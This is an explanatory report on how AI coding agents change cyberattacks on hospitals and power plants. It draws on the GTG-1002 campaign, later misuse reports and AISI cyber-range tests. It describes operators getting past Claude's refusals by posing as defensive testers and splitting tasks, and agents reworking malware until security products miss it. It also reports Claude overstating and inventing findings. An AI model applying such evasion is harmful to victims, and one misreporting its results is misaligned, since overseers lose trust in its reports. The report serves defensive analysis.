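# AI-enabled cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants: what coding agents change, and what limits the damage

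## What are coding agents, and how do intruders reach a hospital or a power plant?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter or disable computers without their owner's permission, usually to steal data, extort money or stop a service. Hospitals and power plants are especially sensitive targets because people outside the organisation can suffer within hours when the computers fail. For decades, skilled people did most of the work of breaking in, using programs that each did one narrow job. AI systems called coding agents can now do much of that work. How much this raises the danger to hospitals and power plants in the near term depends both on what the agents can do and on the targets, which are vulnerable in quite different ways.

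### The agent loop

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools so that it can write and run code, read the results and continue over many steps. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or start a program on its own. Ordinary software called the harness does this for it, and also supplies the model with instructions and memory.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work together. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a final message to the user or asks for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it asks for a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the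 model, which chooses again. The loop ends when the model stops asking for tools.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the record of them can exceed the model's context window, the limit every model has on how much text it can handle at once. Once the text passes a certain length, Codex replaces the earlier history with a much shorter version, so that the agent can continue with a working record of what has happened. Long jobs, such as breaking into a large network, depend on shortening the history in this way.

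*Building effective agents*, a guide first published in 2024 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. In an agent, the model chooses the steps as it goes, based on the result of each one. A conventional attack script tends to fail when the target isn't what its author expected, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else. According to the guide, however, agents cost more to run, and an early mistake can lead to more in later steps.

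Programming suits the loop unusually well because the agent can run tests on its code and use any failures to improve the next attempt. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison described coding agents as "brute force tools for finding solutions to coding problems", if the user can state a clear goal and supply tools for working towards it.

Finding security flaws is much like debugging. A security flaw is a programming error that an outsider can take advantage of, and an exploit is code or a method that does so. A programmer who debugs software reads the code, guesses where it goes wrong and runs it to check the guess. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's model following these steps to search for unknown flaws. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The skill came with general gains in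 coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. An earlier Claude model had turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

But those results come from favourable conditions. In the searches for unknown flaws, the model had the program's source code and a private copy to run, and a checking tool reliably separated real memory errors from false reports. An outsider attacking a hospital often has neither source code nor a copy of the hospital's network to test on, and each wrong guess may set off an alarm.

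### The stages of an intrusion

Finding a flaw is only one part of a break-in. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, sorts attackers' behaviour into fifteen tactical goals in its public catalogue, ATT&CK. Intruders skip some goals and repeat others, but a break-in usually runs roughly as follows.

The intruder begins by finding targets and gathering information about them. Much of this information is public, such as staff names, suppliers, job advertisements that mention particular software, and which machines can be reached from the internet. The intruder then gains access, often through a deceptive email, a stolen password or an unrepaired flaw in one of those machines. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) cites figures from the telecommunications company Verizon in which abused passwords and exploited flaws are among the leading ways in.

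Intruders rarely start on the machine they want to reach. The first one they compromise may belong to a receptionist or an outside contractor, so they explore the network, steal more account names and passwords, and try to gain an administrator's permissions. They can then move to other machines in the same network, which is called lateral movement. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notes that intruders may do this with legitimate credentials and the tools already built into the operating system, which can be harder to notice than software they bring with them. Activity under a stolen nurse's password, for example, looks much like the nurse's own activity to a monitoring system. Meanwhile, the intruders try to keep a way back in, stay in contact with the compromised machines, and avoid or disable anything that might reveal them.

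The last step is theft or disruption. A spy copies documents and may stay for months. A ransomware gang locks or steals the victim's data, often both, and demands payment.

Much of an intruder's work between first access and final damage is reading unfamiliar output, deciding what it means and picking the next step, which is also what the agent loop does. Koch calls the result "attack compression", meaning that agents cut the time, skill and cost of each stage without needing a new kind of attack. Koch's paper reviews other people's evidence and reports no new experiment, so it gives a reason to expect the effect but doesn't measure it. Koch also says that advanced intrusions still depend on access, context and the judgement of the person in charge.

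### What has to fail before people come to harm

Information technology (IT) covers office computers, servers, patient records, email and billing, while operational technology (OT) covers the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment.

Cyberattacks harm hospitals mainly by cutting off their IT systems. After ransomware struck the University of Mississippi Medical Center in February 2026, the centre closed its clinics and cancelled elective procedures, though its hospitals and emergency rooms stayed open (Associated Press, 2026). The systems that went down included the electronic record system, which held medical histories, test results, billing, appointment bookings and charts (Siegler, 2026). Without these, a clinic still has doctors and working equipment, but its staff don't know which patients are due that morning or what their last blood tests showed. Officials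 caused part of the outage themselves by taking network systems down as a precaution while they worked out how far the attack had spread. The clinics reopened on 2 March, more than a week after the attack, once staff had regained access to patient records (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

The effects can also spread to hospitals that were not attacked. Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire began turning ambulances away on 9 November 2026 after a cyber incident. EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026) reported that it was still doing so in early December, and that nearby Cheshire Medical Center had asked ambulance crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere if it was safe.

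A power plant has office IT too. An intruder who locks the billing system causes expense and embarrassment, but the turbines can keep turning. To do physical harm, the intruder has to reach the OT or create enough doubt that the operator shuts the plant down as a precaution.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how such equipment works. A sensor measures something, such as pressure or temperature. A controller compares the reading with the value engineers have set and sends a command to a valve, motor or circuit breaker. This cycle repeats continuously and takes from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. Operators supervise the process through displays called human-machine interfaces, which show the plant's state and let them change its settings.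 An intruder who controls a display can therefore mislead the operators without touching the machinery, or blank the screen so that they have to run the plant without seeing its state. In one NIST example, a power company loses the communications it uses for monitoring and control, which could force a large generating unit offline. In a bad case, the resulting power imbalance could cascade into blackouts over a wide area.

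Dangerous processes often have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. NIST describes the best-known type as typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes. Engineers traditionally kept the safety system physically apart from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one could not disable the other, but some modern designs let the two communicate. MITRE's separate catalogue for industrial control systems includes two attacker goals that are missing from its list for office networks: impairing the physical process, and preventing safety functions and operators from responding.

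For these reasons, an attack on a plant usually takes longer than an attack on an office. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an attack on a plant into two stages. In the first, which resembles ordinary espionage, the intruder breaks into the company or one of its suppliers and collects information about the plant, much of which is stored on the office network. In the second, the intruder develops an attack for that particular installation, tests it on similar or identical equipment, and then delivers it. The second stage requires knowledge of the physical process and the engineers' design decisions, and it may begin long after the first.

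Assante and Lee judged that disrupting a control system is much easier than making the process do something chosen in advance, such as wrecking a particular machine. They also pointed out that companies that connect controllers directly to the internet let intruders skip the first stage, which remains a concern after the 2026 attacks on PLCs. Even trying to list the devices on a control network may knock out communications, they noted, so a clumsy intruder, human or automated, could stop equipment by accident.

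The agent loop probably helps less in the second stage than in the first. An agent improves its work by trying things and reading the results. This is slower and more expensive with a turbine than with software, where a test takes seconds and costs almost nothing. An attacker who wants a reliable physical effect needs a copy of the equipment or a good simulation of it, or else must experiment on the live plant, where the operators may notice.

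### Why the old equipment stays

Defenders struggle partly because the systems they protect are old. NIST puts the usual life of IT components at three to five years and that of operational technology (OT) at 10 to 15, and some OT systems last more than 20. Many industrial processes run continuously, so owners have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead to change any software. Both the manufacturer and the owner need to test the update first, because a fault could stop production or endanger people. Sometimes no update exists because the manufacturer has stopped supporting the operating system.

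The owner also cannot always add protection to the device itself. Older controllers may lack the memory for encryption or even password checks, and anti-malware software may not exist for them. Some manufacturers withdraw support if the customer installs another company's security product. In such cases, NIST advises putting the protection around the device, for instance with a firewall that inspects the traffic going to it.

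Hospitals have a similar problem. Scanners and laboratory analysers are computers built into expensive machines, and a hospital cannot readily replace a working scanner just because its software is old. The building may also depend on OT for heating, ventilation and door locks.

### Who attacks, and what AI could change

Criminals who seek payment are the most familiar threat to hospitals. They exploit the fact that a hospital that cannot read its records is under great pressure to get them back. These criminals also have reason to exaggerate their attacks. EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026) reported that a group called Byod claimed to have accessed 36,000 systems and patient data at UNM Health in New Mexico. UNM Health officials said that the attack had reached only end-user devices, not core servers, and denied paying. Victims also have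 reason to play attacks down, so early accounts from either side deserve some caution.

States mostly want intelligence, or the ability to disrupt a rival's services later. Assante and Lee observed that quiet access to a control system is often worth more to an intruder than an immediate attack, because the intruder can still attack later. States can also pay for the specialists and test equipment needed to cause a planned physical effect. Politically motivated groups, some with ties to governments, want attention for a cause. A brief, visible disruption at a poorly protected site may serve them as well as a sophisticated attack on a large plant.

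AI could add to the danger from any of these attackers by letting each skilled attacker run more attacks or by letting more people attack. These two possibilities require different evidence. The number of attempts that hospitals and utilities face is roughly the number of people able to mount one multiplied by the number each can run. If a hundred competent groups each went from five targets a year to fifty, the total would rise tenfold. Nine hundred new groups working at the old pace would produce the same rise, but they might have other motives, less patience and less understanding of what they could break.

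Carlini and colleagues offer some evidence for both effects. They ran many copies of the model in parallel, each on a different part of a program, which multiplies one expert's effort. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. Still, these were professional engineers at the company that built the model, and disabling a hospital takes much more than an exploit. So far, the real-world evidence is stronger that agents multiply expert effort, and it includes the 2025 espionage campaign in which intruders used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

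Koch does not expect every small-time criminal to become an advanced hacker, and reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre holds a similar view. The Centre thinks that in the near term only highly capable attackers are likely to get the full benefit of the most advanced AI, while a wider group adapts commercial and open models for more modest gains. Koch worries more that a few experts could build AI-driven services and sell them to many customers, as criminals already do with other tools. These customers would need little skill, and to a hospital their attacks might look just like those of novices who had learned to use an agent directly.

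## How does a coding agent let one team attack many organisations at once?

The best documented case of a small team using a coding agent against many organisations is an espionage campaign from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of an intrusion rather than choosing targets and approving attacks. People had still directed the work closely in an extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025, whose victims included healthcare organisations.

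### Who did what in the GTG-1002 campaign

Before attacking anyone, the operators built a framework for running many agents at once. It broke an intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, gave each job to a separate instance of Claude, and kept the results for later jobs to use. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said building this framework was the hardest part of the operation and took the most human labour. The agents mainly used ordinary open-source security programs, and the group's own programming went into connecting these programs to the model. Claude is trained to refuse harmful work, so the operators posed as employees of a security firm carrying out defensive tests. Each small job also looked harmless on its own.

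Once the framework was running, an operator entered a target, and the agents listed the services they could reach and looked for weaknesses. They worked on several targets in parallel and kept separate notes on each. According to Klein, they then stopped until a person had reviewed the results.

The next stage was to find a way in. In one example from Anthropic, the agents took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, write and test an exploit, use it to break in and start exploring the network. The operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the exploit before the agents used it.

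*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes in more detail what happened inside a victim's network. The agents used a flaw in a public web server to pass commands into the victim's internal cloud systems, collected keys and other credentials there, and used them to reach more machines. They also changed their approach when they found unexpected systems. People reviewed the stolen credentials and decided whether the agents could enter especially sensitive systems.

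In another of Anthropic's examples, stealing the contents of a database took the agents two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes. The agents logged in with stolen credentials, worked out how the database was organised, copied account details, created a new account to keep access, and sorted the data by its intelligence value. The operator then approved the final selection. The agents also kept notes throughout, so an operator could resume after a break or hand the job to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

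In a summary of the case, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. At the busiest times, the agents sent several requests per second, which no human team could match.

Most of the attempted break-ins failed. Claude also often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check whatever it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They could quickly test a password by trying to log in, but it probably takes longer to establish that a supposedly secret document is already on the company's website.

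### How far to trust the account

Many security researchers doubted the report when it came out, and some called it "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attacking machines. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without them other organisations couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them too.

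Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, said outsiders could not tell which tasks the AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done. This matters for the 80 to 90% figure because intruders automated much of their scanning and password testing long before language models existed. If Claude only started a scanner that would have run unattended anyway, counting the scan as AI work exaggerates the change.

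Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) compared the agents to hacking toolkits that have been useful for decades without making attacks much more severe. It also raised the possibility that the group would have done better by hand, since few of the intrusions succeeded. The security researcher Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much reliable work out of models that often frustrate legitimate users.

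Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the case, because it sells the model involved and used the case to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence. WDBO noted that the company was planning to offer shares to the public when it published a further misuse report in September 2026. Anthropic also made at least one large error. Its summary first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, and the next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

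Anthropic has answered some of this. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, repeated the main figures under oath in December 2025, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham said that the partners who received the indicators included other AI developers. Later, Guru and colleagues published some of the technical detail that Easterly had found missing. All of this comes from Anthropic's staff. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists the case in its public catalogue of attacks, but the entry draws on Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

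The attribution to China rests partly on evidence that the company has not made public. Klein mentioned overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and logs showing that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could have built its own, and suggested that the group may have wanted people to notice.

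Cases that other organisations found support the general picture better. In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io discovered 13 servers in Hong Kong that held stolen source code, exploit scripts and the attackers' logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reported that these attackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to rework exploits and build phishing pages, which imitate real login pages to collect passwords. They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) later described a second campaign with different infrastructure and targets.

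Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a case that supports the sceptics as well. A Chinese-speaking operator had attacked more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly with an agent that ran on a DeepSeek model. The agent accidentally made the operator's whole working directory public, including its own logs. In a session from May 2026, it tried to exploit a flaw in one product, concluded that hardly any of the 84 installations it had found would be vulnerable, and switched to a more promising product with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled around 100 of those and found three running a vulnerable version. All of its attacks failed because the exploit needed a page that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the targets had one.

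Unit 42 estimated that the agent had done hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. None of its autonomous attacks succeeded, but its operator, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. Agents can carry an attack through many steps without help, so Anthropic's account of how GTG-1002 worked is plausible. There is much less evidence that they break in more reliably than a person does.

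### How much faster can a partly automated team work?

Even if an AI does 90% of the work, the remaining 10% limits how fast the whole team can go. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who applied the argument to computers with several processors in the 1960s. Let *a* be the share of the labour that the AI takes over, and let *k* be how many times faster it does that share. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, people still need 1 − *a* for their part, and the AI needs *a*/*k* for the rest. The speed-up is therefore:

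speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours by hand and AI does 80 of those hours' work ten times faster. The AI needs eight hours and people still need 20, so the job takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI took no time, the job would still take 20 hours. If AI does a share *a* of the work, the speed-up therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − *a*), which is five times at 80% and ten times at 90%. The gap between Anthropic's lower and upper estimates matters more than it seems to, because the maximum speed-up is twice as high at the upper estimate.

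False findings reduce the gain because people have to check them. The table shows the effect of adding ten hours of checking for every 100 hours of the original job.

| Share of labour automated | AI ten times faster | Ceiling, with infinitely fast AI | AI ten times faster, with checking | Ceiling, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times | 2.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 3.4 times | 5 times |

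The same ten hours have a larger effect at 90%, where they double the human part of the job and so halve the ceiling. Past a certain point, a more accurate model helps an attacker more than a faster one.

However, Anthropic's percentages may not measure labour time, so it would be a mistake to put them straight into the formula. The company described the 80 to 90% as a share of the tactical work in some places and of the whole campaign in others, while Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was a share of the campaign's tasks. If an operation consists of nine tasks that take an hour each and one that takes nine hours, automating the nine short ones automates 90% of the tasks but only half the labour, so the ceiling is two. Anthropic based its estimate on request volumes and patterns of activity, which show what Claude did but not how long people spent building the framework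 or discussing the results elsewhere.

Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator, which comes closer to measuring labour. Taken literally, this is about a tenfold gain, which 90% automation allows only if the operator spends no time checking the AI's work. Either the AI took over more than 90% of the labour or the estimate is too high.

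An attacker with many targets may care more about how many jobs one person can run at once than about how much sooner a team can finish one job, which Amdahl's law describes. The operator can turn to a second target while the agents work on the first. In Anthropic's break-in example, one to four hours of agent work needed two to ten minutes of human attention. At that ratio, one operator could in principle supervise about 24 to 30 such break-ins at once. If each also needed half an hour of checking, the number would drop to between two and six.

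The framework takes the same amount of work to build however many organisations it is used against. If building it took 300 hours and attacking one organisation by hand took 100, building it for a single target would waste time. Spread over 30 targets, the building time would add only ten hours to each attack. This kind of automation is therefore more useful to attackers who go after many victims.

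### What else grows with the number of targets

More attempts are useful only if the agents can cope with the differences between networks. Agents can adjust where a fixed script would fail, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains several examples. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days by finding one method that worked and having agents adapt it slightly to each company.

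Attackers can also use agents to change their code so that it avoids detection. Security products often recognise malicious software by features of earlier copies, so attackers have to spend time changing a program each time it becomes recognisable. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products could detect its software and, if they could, altered and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic argued that such attackers could, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. This argument applies less to products that look for suspicious behaviour than to those that look for known software.

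Attackers can now use AI to sort through stolen data that people once had to read themselves. The Russian group used it to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. A French-speaking political activist, working alone, built a search engine that combined newly stolen files with tens of millions of records from older breaches, so that users could look up members of a political movement by name. Extortionists can use AI in the same way to find the records that will put the most pressure on a victim.

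Language is also less of a barrier. Anthropic's clearest example involves propaganda rather than hacking. A French advertising company used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. Most of them drew little response from real readers, so the case shows only that text in many languages has become easy to produce. An intruder can use the same ability to write a deceptive email to a foreign hospital or to read the files found there, though it is unclear how many more people such emails would fool.

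However, speed makes an attacker easier to notice. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of its first confirmed attack. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, argued that fast, large-scale hacking suits attackers who care more about reaching as many targets as possible than about staying hidden. By the same reasoning, it should suit ransomware gangs, who need to stay hidden only until they demand payment.

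### What has changed since GTG-1002

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It discusses hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and competitors copying Anthropic's models. The hackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

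This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise, which answers the main complaint about its earlier report. Microsoft had independently described the Russian group's way of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi in July. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases, not typical ones, and Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that it gave no overall figures for misuse. The cases can therefore show that a type of misuse is possible, but not how common it is.

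The biggest change since 2025 is that GTG-1002's way of working has spread well beyond one state-sponsored group. The French-speaking activist tracked 42 organisations, including political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. That success rate is much higher than GTG-1002's, though the targets were probably easier. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, some in healthcare and energy. Its agents also searched for new flaws around the clock, and in one month a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws the maker has not yet issued a fix for.

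Criminals connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters reached many organisations by breaking into their suppliers. They broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Much of the scale in these cases came from the suppliers' existing connections to their customers' systems, which the agents helped the criminals exploit faster.

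The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reported a similar case found by Google, in which a financially motivated group used a framework of several agents to collect thousands of passwords and other credentials. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to prefer attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

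Attackers can now also download publicly available frameworks that reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to develop, and several of the groups in Anthropic's report used them. In the earlier example, this would remove a large part of the 300 hours, so automation would save time overall with far fewer targets. Some attackers do not pay for the AI. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

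According to Anthropic, people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. The attackers still got in by familiar methods, and none of the attacks depended on a technique that was entirely new to defenders. More autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm, since a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

Most of the malicious users Anthropic catches also seem to be far less ambitious than GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. More than two-thirds of them had used Claude to develop malicious software or other tools for an attack, but only 54, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement. However, the study points to a shift towards more dangerous use. On the company's own scale, the share of accounts that posed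 at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. GTG-1002 received the maximum score even though it used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its framework linked those techniques into a continuous operation.

Anthropic concluded that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible reward much the same, so targets that attackers would previously have ignored become worthwhile. These may include small hospitals and local utilities. A gang that would not have spent a week of a skilled person's time on a rural hospital might well spend an hour, even if most such attempts fail.

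## How well do current models attack company networks in tests?

A gang may need only an hour of human work to attack a small hospital, but the attack does harm only if the agent gets through the hospital's network. Reports of real campaigns cannot show how often that happens, partly because many failed attempts go unnoticed. In a controlled test, every model attacks the same target and the testers also count the failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines AI models before and after release, has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 and has had to keep building harder tests as the models improved.

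### How long a task can a model finish?

AISI's simpler tests are self-contained problems. In a capture-the-flag problem, for example, the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could solve any expert-level problems of this kind before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

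A success rate like this depends on how hard the problems are, so it is difficult to compare across tests. AISI therefore also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes with a given success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. It then runs the models on all the tasks and uses their success rates to work out the task length at which the chance of success falls to 80%.

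Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that AISI expected it to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes and resemble those in the test. The model itself may need more or less time than the expert. Its horizon would be longer at a 50% threshold, because it may still succeed half the time on much longer tasks.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the words or pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps results for old and new models comparable, but without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. In a related study with the AI security company Irregular, AISI found that newer models gain more from a higher token limit than older ones do, and that they solve some of the harder tasks only late in a long run. An attacker who can pay for more tokens may therefore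 get further than the published time horizons suggest.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to every 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over a year by a factor of:

yearly growth = 2^(12/*d*)

The horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. Starting from 16 minutes, it would reach about two hours after two years at the slower rate and more than nine hours at the faster one.

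The estimate rests on few models, but the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one of them. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering in general, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

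One reason is that the test had become too easy for the models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. When a model solves everything, the test can show that the model's horizon is long but not how long. AISI also had few human timings for those six tasks, so their stated lengths are uncertain.

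The tasks also cover only part of what an intruder does. The testers set up a system with a weakness in it and tell the model to attack it. An intruder in a company network has to decide which of many machines to investigate, remember what it found on each, and use a password from one to enter another. AISI tests these skills in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where attacks can do no harm.

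### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company. According to AISI, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, with flaws deliberately arranged into a chain of 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network and must explore it and move from section to section until it controls all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

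In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that later in the year the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished in six or seven of ten attempts. It also reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, finished in one of ten.

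Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models with similar results. If two equally good models together solved the range nine times in 20 attempts, as the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did, a split at least as uneven as six to three would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The increase from no full solutions to several is much stronger evidence than the ranking of the models that achieved it.

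The network was also weakly defended, according to AISI, and nobody was monitoring it. The model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company networks on its own once it had access, but could not tell from the test whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

### How reliable does each step have to be?

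An attack in many steps gives a model many chances to fail. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, and one failure ended the attempt, the chance of finishing would be the chance of completing a single step, *p*, multiplied by itself 32 times:

chance of finishing = *p*^32

To have a 60% chance of finishing all 32 steps, a model needs a success rate *p* of about 98.4% on each step, which is the 32nd root of 0.6. For a 30% chance, it needs about 96.3%. A model can thus double its overall success rate by gaining about two percentage points on each step, which partly explains how models could go from never completing the range to completing it often within months. The table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer attacks.

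| Success rate per step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 98.4% | 88% | 60% | 20% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Real steps are not equally hard, however. Listing the machines on a network is routine, while getting administrator rights on a particular server may take hours of trial and error. AISI's April results suggest that the hard steps were not spread evenly. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps, 96 of them in its three complete runs, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps each. If every step had been equally hard, they would have averaged about 12. With only seven runs, the difference could be luck, but it fits a pattern in which the model usually got through the early steps and then got stuck at a few difficult ones.

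The steps are not independent either. An administrator's password found early on can make several later steps easy, and a wrong idea about how the network is organised can make them all fail. Most importantly, one failure rarely ends the attempt, because an agent can try again. If a model succeeds on only 75% of its tries but gets three independent tries at each step, it fails a step only when all three tries fail. Its success rate per step is then about 98.4%, and it completes the range about 60% of the time. A fairly unreliable model can therefore complete a long attack if its mistakes only use up tokens, and a larger token budget allows more tries.

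Mistakes may be riskier for an attacker in a real company. A successful run in this example includes about nine failed tries on average, and an alert defender needs to notice only one. An attacker with many targets can accept this risk more easily. With a 30% success rate, a gang that attacks ten similar, poorly defended networks can expect to succeed against about three.

### Zero Energy

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It has since built several harder ones with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps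 and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, whose designers planted a route for the models to find. Zero Energy's builders did not plant one, so a model had to find weaknesses they had missed, as an intruder does in a real network.

Two of the first models AISI tested on the range solved it, although AISI had expected it to stay difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. A technical fault unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with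 more time, more tokens or different instructions.

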